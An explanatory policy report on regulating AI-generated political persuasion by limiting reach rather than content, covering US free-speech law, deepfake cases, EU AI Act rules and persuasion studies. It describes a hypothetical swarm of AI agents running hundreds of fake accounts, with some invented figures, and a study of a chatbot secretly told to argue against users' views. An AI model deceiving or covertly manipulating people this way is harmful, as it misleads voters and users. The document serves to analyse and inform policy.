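# Should AI-generated persuasion be regulated through reach rather than content?

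## What does it mean to regulate reach instead of content?

Governments that want to limit persuasion online can regulate the message or its delivery. A content rule bans, restricts or labels messages because of what they say or how they were made. A reach rule leaves messages lawful but limits how they spread or sets conditions on their spread. The choice matters more now that AI systems can write persuasive text cheaply and in any quantity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that in experiments such text can be as effective as human writing.

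Suppose an operator gives a group of AI agents a single instruction, to turn a region's voters against a planned bridge toll. The agents open several hundred accounts and write 5,000 posts in different voices. They watch which posts draw replies and rewrite the others to match. Most of the posts are opinions, some cite true statistics, and a handful contain invented figures. Researchers call such a group an AI swarm, meaning many AI-run accounts that act together toward one persuasive goal.

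Under a content rule, a person or a program would review each post. A ban on false claims would catch the few posts with invented figures. A labeling rule would require a notice on every machine-written post, which would work only if someone could identify those posts. Posts that state opinions, which make up most of the campaign, would stay up under either rule.

A reach rule could ignore a post's wording. It might, for instance, slow the sharing of any post that passes a set number of viewers in an hour, whoever wrote it. If an operator published 5,000 posts and one took off, the rule would slow that one. The other 4,999, with a few hundred viewers each, might never reach the limit, yet together they could get more views than the popular post. To cover them, the rule would have to count views across all of an operator's accounts, and someone would have to work out which accounts those are.

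It is hard to identify a campaign from single messages. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates whole campaigns on an artificial social platform, in runs of up to 100,000 agents. Some agents play civilians, and others play operators who post and comment under private guidance from a hidden manager. In the simulator, a post has no effect until a feed or search path shows it to a civilian and the software logs the exposure. Every reach rule rests on the same premise, but Olejnik and colleagues built it in as an assumption, and they do not offer their results as estimates of real persuasion.

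### From a slogan to a company policy

The phrase behind the proposal comes from "Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach," a 2018 *Wired* essay by Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations. DiResta says the essay was aimed at bad-faith politicking over how search algorithms work. Her later article covered Facebook's account takedowns and the complaints of censorship from people who had gamed the site. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (2018) introduced that article by asking whether a right to speak amounts to a right to reach millions.

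Elon Musk took up a variant of the phrase in November 2022, shortly after buying Twitter, now X. He said hateful tweets would be "max deboosted & demonetized", according to Semafor's *A list of Twitter's moderation policy changes under Elon Musk*. The following April the company made the phrase its enforcement philosophy. Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* promised public labels on posts whose visibility the company had cut, at first only for possible breaches of its hateful-conduct policy. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, the company can drop a post from search, trends and both main timelines, confine it to the author's profile, or push it down among the replies. It still requires the removal of severe violations. A label cut a post's visibility by 81%, according to company figures reported in PhoneArena's *Twitter limited the reach of 700,000 tweets since April*.

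X limits the reach of some posts, but it chooses them by their content. A legislature that copied the policy into a statute would have to define hateful conduct as carefully as it would for a ban. X also seems to have used a less selective limit. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) examined Twitter debates on the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election, and found that posts with links got less visibility whatever they linked to. It found no systematic reduction for unreliable sources.

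A private company can make such choices on its own. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly reduce the reach of "borderline" posts that break no rule, usually without telling the author or viewers. Governments have much less freedom to do so. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* that a company may host a post and decline to spread it, but US lawmakers, with narrow exceptions, may not restrict speech or its reach.

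Some critics reject the slogan even as company policy. Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *Freedom of reach IS freedom of speech*, calls it a false dichotomy when a platform overrides what users have explicitly chosen to see. That objection is strong against X, which can remove a post from the Following timeline, where people have asked to see it. It is weaker against a limit on recommendations to strangers. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that demotion needs a justification just as removal does, since people speak to be heard, but does not conclude that anyone is owed a large audience. If a platform demotes a post only because its ranking system predicts that the post will bore people, it is harder to say that the platform has wronged the author.

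### What counts as amplification

In this report, reach means how many people are shown a message, and how often. Amplification is an increase in reach caused by someone other than the author, usually through a recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each user sees in a feed, a search page or a list of suggestions. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) explains that these systems draw on users' explicit choices, such as search terms and the accounts they follow, and on inferences from user behavior and sitewide trends.

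It is unclear what counts as an "increase" in reach. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) identifies three meanings of "amplification" in use. Some people use the word for any distribution, so that a widely seen post is an amplified post. Others compare a post's reach with what it would have been on a differently designed platform. A third group uses the word when users are shown posts they did not ask for or whose appearance they cannot explain.

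An account with 80,000 followers publishes a post in the toll campaign. In a day, the ranked feed shows the post to 50,000 people, including 45,000 of the account's followers. In this example, a strictly chronological feed would have shown it to 62,500, because the account posts around the clock and frequent posting increases reach in such feeds. Last year's ranking software would have shown it to 25,000. If the platform had only hosted the post, 500 people would have found it on the account's own page.

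| Meaning of amplification | Comparison | Result for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reach | 50,000 viewers against a threshold of, say, 10,000 | Amplified |
| Against a chronological feed | 50,000 / 62,500 = 0.8 | Reduced by a fifth |
| Against last year's ranking | 50,000 / 25,000 = 2 | Doubled |
| Against bare hosting | 50,000 / 500 = 100 | Amplified a hundredfold |
| Display the user did not choose | 5,000 of 50,000 viewers do not follow the account | Amplified for a tenth of the audience |

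The table's numbers are invented, and a court would seldom have those in the second column. Twitter had the equivalent data for one comparison. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one, so researchers could later divide a set of tweets' reach among users with the ranked timeline by its reach among those without it. Stray and colleagues call this a reasonable definition of amplification for Twitter, but one that does not carry over to other platforms. A chronological feed of every new video on YouTube would be useless, so the baseline would have to come from a simulation, and someone would have to guess how people would have posted under the other design. The table's bare-hosting baseline is close to the one Keller's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adopts, and it counts nearly everything in a feed as amplified.

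US bills have not settled the matter. The proposed JAMA Act (the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act) addressed the "material enhancement" of an item's prominence by a personalized algorithm. Because a page has limited slots, showing one item always enhances its prominence at the expense of another, so the wording comes close to covering distribution itself. The bill also referred to ranking that relies on information specific to an individual. That includes a list of followed accounts, so even reaching the 45,000 followers might count. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act instead exempted ordering that a reasonable user could understand at a glance, such as chronological, alphabetical or random order, and results for something a user "specifically searches for".

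Even after defining reach, a regulator must decide how to count it. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) compared the reach of opposing sides on several political topics. For videos about Israel and Palestine, pooling hourly snapshots showed a highly significant difference between the sides (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴⁶), but comparing accounts showed no significant difference (p = 0.81). A regulator who relied on the pooled figures would have accused TikTok of suppressing one side.

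### Who stands between author and audience

The toll campaign runs through social feeds, where the agents write the posts and a platform's recommender system determines who sees them. A reach rule would clearly apply to the platform in that case. AI persuasion also uses other channels, and in some of them no separate party controls who sees the messages.

Paid posts still go through a distributor, the platform's advertising system. *The Digital Architectures of Social Media* (2019), which compares campaigning on four platforms in the 2016 US election, distinguishes the reach a post gains through the feed from what it calls override, where a campaign pays to push the post further than the ranking would have carried it, as with "boosting" on Facebook. An AI agent can buy and test such placements as readily as it writes posts, but a regulator can count the sales.

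A search engine that answers with an AI summary both writes and distributes the text. When a user types a question about the toll, the search company's own model composes a reply from pages it has found. The operator can try to influence that reply by planting pages for the model to use, and the company can exclude them. But a cap on how often the summary appears would restrict the company's own output.

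One-to-one chat has no intermediary between the chatbot and the reader. The chatbot composes each reply for one person, so each message has a reach of one, however many conversations the system is holding. Its total audience can still be very large. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. Brown distinguishes this case from one in which a user copies AI-generated text onto a social platform, where ranking again affects who sees it. *The Digital Architectures of Social Media* had already noted that ranking has little influence on messaging apps when messages go directly from one user to another. A legislature could still limit how long people chat or how many users a service may take on, but that would ration the service rather than regulate amplification. Regulating amplification alone would therefore leave a serious gap if chatbots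 persuade as effectively as posts do.

### The US legal vocabulary

Most of the litigation on these questions is American, and much of it depends on whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) sets out the test for each. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means they presume it unconstitutional and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. It must serve an important or substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

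A ban on false statements about the toll is content-based. A cap on how far any post can spread in an hour appears content-neutral. A cap on political posts alone limits reach but is still content-based, so a law does not qualify for the more lenient test for content-neutral laws just because it regulates distribution.

It can be hard to tell whether a law regulates reach or content. The Supreme Court has treated a city's billboard ordinance as content-neutral because it singled out no subject, even though an inspector had to read each sign to learn whether it advertised something located elsewhere. But a federal trial court treated a Virginia law limiting minors' time on social media as content-based because it exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports or entertainment.

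Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, instead governs who is legally liable for what users post. Its first operative clause bars treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that in good faith restricts "access to or availability of" material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, also bars state laws inconsistent with it but leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law untouched.

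The platform therefore generally has a defense for the swarm's posts, but the operator doesn't, because the operator supplied the information. The second clause also covers a platform that chooses to demote the posts. A search company whose model writes a summary has a weaker defense, because the statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes two rulings against Meta in which a federal court in California found that a platform's use of generative AI to enhance or revise advertising might fall outside Section 230. The court set no fixed rule and treated the size of the platform's contribution as a question of fact.

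Neither protective clause mentions recommending, but the statute's definitions include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Courts have disagreed about whether the protection covers a platform's own recommendations.

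## Why not regulate what the AI says?

Legislators have tried to regulate AI persuasion directly by banning deceptive deepfakes, requiring labels on AI-made material, and banning manipulative techniques. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, usually made with AI, of something a person never said or did. US states have mostly used bans and labels. By 2025 at least 20 of them had passed laws on false synthetic media in campaigns, according to Stewart and Littau in *The Right to Lie with AI?* Texas made it a crime to distribute deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election, while Michigan required a label. The European Union also requires labels and bans certain manipulative techniques.

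### Lies and the First Amendment

A deepfake ban punishes a kind of falsehood, and the US government usually cannot punish a statement just because it is false. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the act by six votes to three, though no opinion had a majority. Four justices applied a test close to strict scrutiny and pointed out that a public database of medal recipients could have exposed such lies. Two others agreed with the result but used a more lenient test, and thought that a narrower law requiring proof of specific harm might survive.

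Laws against fraud and defamation survive First Amendment challenges because they require more than falsity. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, an analysis by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, describes fraud as a knowing misrepresentation made to obtain money or another material benefit. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Both kinds of law already apply to AI-generated messages.

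Lower courts have applied *Alvarez* to politics. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false campaign material about ballot questions. If the bridge toll were on the ballot, a law like that would be the obvious way to act against the campaign's invented figures. *Alvarez* may not last, however. In First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, Stewart calls it a "pretty precarious decision" and notes that only a few of the justices who decided it are still on the Court.

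### Election deepfakes in court

The best-known test of a deepfake law began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day.

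One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute deepfakes. It banned audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if the material was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. Anyone who received a banned deepfake could sue and seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

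In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, the state's election deepfake law, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections. But because the law was content-based, the state also had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and it could not. The law required no proof that a deepfake had deceived or harmed anyone. It penalized deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. California's expert argued that false content spreads too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two tools on X, the user-written corrections called Community Notes and the chatbot Grok. Mendez did not find that these tools work well enough to protect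 an election, but California lost the point because it had the burden of proof.

The companion law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which gives one party's account, platforms had to give users a way to report election deepfakes, respond to reports within 36 hours, and remove or label the deepfakes the statute covered. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides the law, because removing and labeling other people's posts are decisions a publisher makes. He did not rule on the First Amendment question. A state law that ordered platforms to demote posts would face the same objection.

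California appealed in September 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists the case as open and the plaintiffs' March 2026 answering brief as the latest filing.

Two other trial courts have also found First Amendment violations, though their rulings do not bind other courts. Hawaii had banned the reckless distribution of "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in January 2026, finding that it discriminated "based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026). Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking a new law on election deepfakes.

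Minnesota's law remains in force. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake close to an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or should know that it is fake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared his Harris video without the parody label. The Eighth Circuit ruled against both in February 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports. Kohls had no standing to sue, because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson, who had voted for the law, had standing but had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

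The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It later refused to rehear the case, and the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with a separate suit by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that a judge dismissed the Section 230 claim in X's suit in December 2025 but did not address the First Amendment claim. X amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the amended version, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution.

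### Do labels work?

A label leaves the message up and tells people how it was made, so it looks milder than a ban. Before the California and Hawaii rulings, Stewart and Littau told First Amendment Watch that mandatory labels were the measure most likely to survive in court. Mendez then applied strict scrutiny to California's parody disclaimer and rejected it. The required text would have filled the screen in many of the videos, and he wrote that it "would kill the joke". A small notice on an ordinary campaign ad might fare better because both objections would be weaker.

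Labels also have to change what people believe, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

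Labels had a different effect on news headlines. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered both perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headline was true or false. One possible explanation is that readers can judge an argument regardless of who wrote it but have to take a headline on trust. If so, labels would do little against the opinion posts that make up most of the toll campaign, and would reduce readers' trust in accurate AI-written news.

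People also remove labels when they share content. Kohls had marked his video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was parody, and Franson shared Musk's version. A platform could attach a label that stays with the file, but it would first have to identify the file as needing one.

For text, that means detecting AI writing. FIRE asserts that no technology can reliably tell whether AI produced a piece of media, which is now too strong for text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested several detectors and found that the best one made very few errors on medium-length and long passages. Social media posts are often much shorter, though. And if people wrote ten million posts a day on a platform, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would mislabel 50,000 a day. AI companies can build a hidden watermark into their models' output, but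 an operator can run a model that has none. FIRE argues more convincingly that once most AI content carries a label, people may take an unlabeled fake for the real thing.

Many people use AI to polish posts that express their own views. Even with a perfect detector of AI-generated text, a label would not distinguish these people from one operator running several hundred accounts.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

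The EU's AI Act covers more than false statements. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

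On paper, the article covers manipulation through true statements, which falsity tests miss. In the toll campaign, several hundred accounts pretend to be unconnected residents, which is plausibly a deceptive technique even when every post is accurate. But a regulator would also have to show that the pretense impaired voters' judgment, changed their decisions, and was likely to cause significant harm. Losing a vote on a bridge toll may not qualify as significant harm. The article is much better suited to a chatbot that pressures a lonely user into handing over savings than to a political campaign.

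Article 50 contains the Act's transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way. Professional users of AI must disclose any deepfakes they make, though the duty is lighter for satire and art. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could use that exception by having an employee approve each batch of posts.

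These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, with a later deadline of December 2, 2026 for generators already on the market to add the machine-readable marks. The European Commission had proposed February 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled on the December date. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms' recommender systems.

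### Persuasion that is true and lawful

The main weakness of content rules is that much persuasion contains no false statement to ban. Suppose the toll is $4 a day. One of the swarm's posts correctly says that a commuter who crosses on 250 days a year would pay $1,000, but leaves out that the toll would fund repairs needed to keep the bridge open. A fact-checker would have to pass this post, along with the campaign's many opinion posts.

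Misleading material of this kind can matter more than outright falsehood. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on how much different posts lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine with data on how many people had seen the posts. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but relatively few people saw them, while stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical content had an estimated 46 times the total effect of flagged misinformation. The estimate relies on survey answers rather than observed vaccinations, and it covers one topic on one platform. But these limits are unlikely to account for so large a gap, and a perfectly enforced ban on falsehoods would have left most of the effect in place.

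A legislature could extend its ban from false statements to misleading ones. Officials would then have to decide which omissions matter in a political argument, and a government that supported the toll would have an obvious interest in the answer. US courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to such a ban. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current doctrine already protects most harmful AI-generated political content because that content does not fit the recognized exceptions. Mei considers this a failure and wants courts to rebuild the doctrine, but a legislator drafting a bill now has to work with it as it stands.

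### Where content rules are the better tool

Limiting reach makes little sense when a message harms each person who believes it. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to get $20,000 from a grandmother reaches only one person. Fraud law can punish that call regardless of audience size, but a cap on distribution would never apply to it.

The same is true of impersonating a real person. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind them $6 million under rules against disguising a caller's number. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, so even a blatant case was not easy to prosecute. Impersonation law is less useful against the toll campaign, because its operator can invent commuters instead of copying real ones.

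Lies about when, where and how to vote are probably the best target for a new content rule. They are easy to check, have little value as opinion, and can't be usefully corrected after the polls close. Mendez suggested that California could have limited its law to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.

Even here the wording has to be narrow. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative election group, from Minnesota's election misinformation law, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The group wanted to say that people with felony convictions may not vote until they regain all their civil rights, regardless of a newer state law. Its *Plaintiff Appellants Principal Brief* (2024) presents that as a claim about what the constitution requires. The state could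 see it as false information about who may vote, a dispute that doesn't arise when a post gives the wrong election date.

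## How much does AI persuasion depend on reach?

Limiting reach will reduce persuasion only to the extent that persuasion depends on how many people see a message. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to AI and points out that almost all research on AI persuasion skips the first step, because researchers pay participants to read or watch the messages.

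The two steps multiply:

People persuaded = people reached × average effect per person reached

Suppose 50,000 people see one of the toll campaign's posts, and it turns one in a thousand of them against the toll. The campaign gains 50 opponents of the toll. Doubling either the post's persuasiveness or its audience would raise that to 100. This calculation is crude. It ignores the order in which people see messages, for instance, and treats a glance at a post the same as a careful reading.

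Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while messages rarely differ that much in how persuasive they are. If so, an ordinary post that spreads widely will usually change more minds than a very persuasive post that few people see. This is probably the best empirical argument for regulating reach, and it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the post.

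### What an audience costs

Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supports in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others chatted with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Each treatment raised support by about 13 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and about 5 points remained a month later. The second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer model and two more issues, and the chatbot did no better than the ads.

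The team then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 views of a YouTube ad cost about $50. But an ad that interrupts someone's video will have less effect than one that a paid participant has to watch, so the team asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The team used the lowest, which cut the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. At five cents a view, that comes to $100 for each persuaded voter.

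Few people will click on an ad to argue with a chatbot. The team spent $199.74 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If the full 5-point effect carried over, each persuaded voter cost $74. Recruiting people through Prolific, a site where they take paid surveys, lowered that to $48.

A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade 10,000 voters through video ads, or between about 13,500 and 20,800 through chatbots. The table adds three variations on these estimates.

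| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters persuaded for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 10,000 |
| Chatbot, recruited through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | 13,500 |
| Chatbot, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 20,800 |
| Variation: video ad, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 | 140,000 |
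| Variation: chatbot, Meta ads at half price | $1.87 | 5 | $37 | 27,000 |
| Variation: chatbot, no recruitment cost | $0.05 | 5 | $1 | 1,000,000 |

The estimates discount the ads by 99% but do not discount the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since people recruited on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from Meta. Participants may also trust a chatbot more when they meet it in a scientific study, as Hedrih (2026) points out in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* With the experts' median discount, ads would persuade about seven times as many voters per dollar as the cheapest chatbot, so the finding that chatbots are cheaper deserves little weight.

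The number of people a campaign can reach is also limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign would run out of users after spending about $263,000 and persuading 5,500 voters. The team estimated that showing its ad on Meta to half of all American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters.

The cost breakdown is more reliable than the comparison. Of the $3.68 that a conversation cost on Meta, $3.63 was spent on finding someone to talk to. The last row of the table removes that cost, as if people came to the chatbot by themselves, and the number of persuaded voters rises more than seventyfold. Hundreds of millions of people already open a chatbot every week without any campaign paying to bring them there. But the increase also depends on a conversation someone starts for their own reasons being as persuasive as one in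 a survey.

### What conversation adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and the model tried to move them toward a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They could leave after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

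Some participants read a 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, or about 3 to 3.6 points on the scale. This implies that the written message alone moved people by about 7 points. A short text like those in a feed could therefore produce most of the measured effect without a chat. In experiments on controversial US issues, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

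The *Science* experiments also link persuasion to inaccuracy. Models persuaded best when instructed to supply many facts. This made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, but also less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

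The persuasion does not seem to depend on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model that produces facts quickly seems to run out of good ones. A ban on falsehoods would remove some of its claims but probably leave much of its persuasive power. Such bans have the same weakness against the toll campaign's posts.

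*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper in *Nature*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. It randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video ads. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, conversations of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many of the two papers' experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, notes that the models' claims were less accurate when they argued for right-wing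 positions. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear in real politics.

Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with campaign messages in two experiments with 19,145 people. On in-state tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5, overturning the 2025 finding that the two were about equal. If the lasting effect grew by the same proportion, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to roughly $32–$49. That is still a modest change compared with Tappin's range of audiences, about what a campaign would gain if the price of an audience fell by a third.

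Models now also beat professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with championship debaters, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In another test, when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, about 50 words every minute and a half, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Without this limit, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 with the limit.

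These effects fade. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In the study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that starts early would have to reach the same people again before the vote, so how often it can reach people matters as well as how many it can reach.

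### A chatbot in everyday use

In all of these studies, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

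For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a proposal for $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated an effect of 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the hidden persuasion, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

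Part of the explanation is that many people never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

Zaller's two steps help show how much of the shortfall this explains. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. The product, about 0.035, matches the overall result apart from rounding. If everyone had heard the argument, the effect would have doubled to about 0.07, still a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the shortfall, and weak acceptance for the remaining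 factor of about five.

The type of exposure therefore matters as well as the amount. In a typical hidden attempt, the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings read more arguments but did not change their views more. A rule that only counted exposures would treat a passing remark the same as a sustained argument.

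Earlier in the experiment, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media and secretly told some of the chatbots to take a favorable view of it. Those chatbots raised participants' opinion of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion was much more effective when people were already discussing the topic, as a voter would be when asking an assistant whether the bridge toll is a good idea.

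The design also limits what a determined company could learn from the study. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, and they expect the effect would be smaller on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Many researchers who study elections doubt that AI has changed much. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". False and slanted posts were already easy to write, and most went unnoticed, so a tool that makes them easier to write mostly adds more posts that nobody reads.

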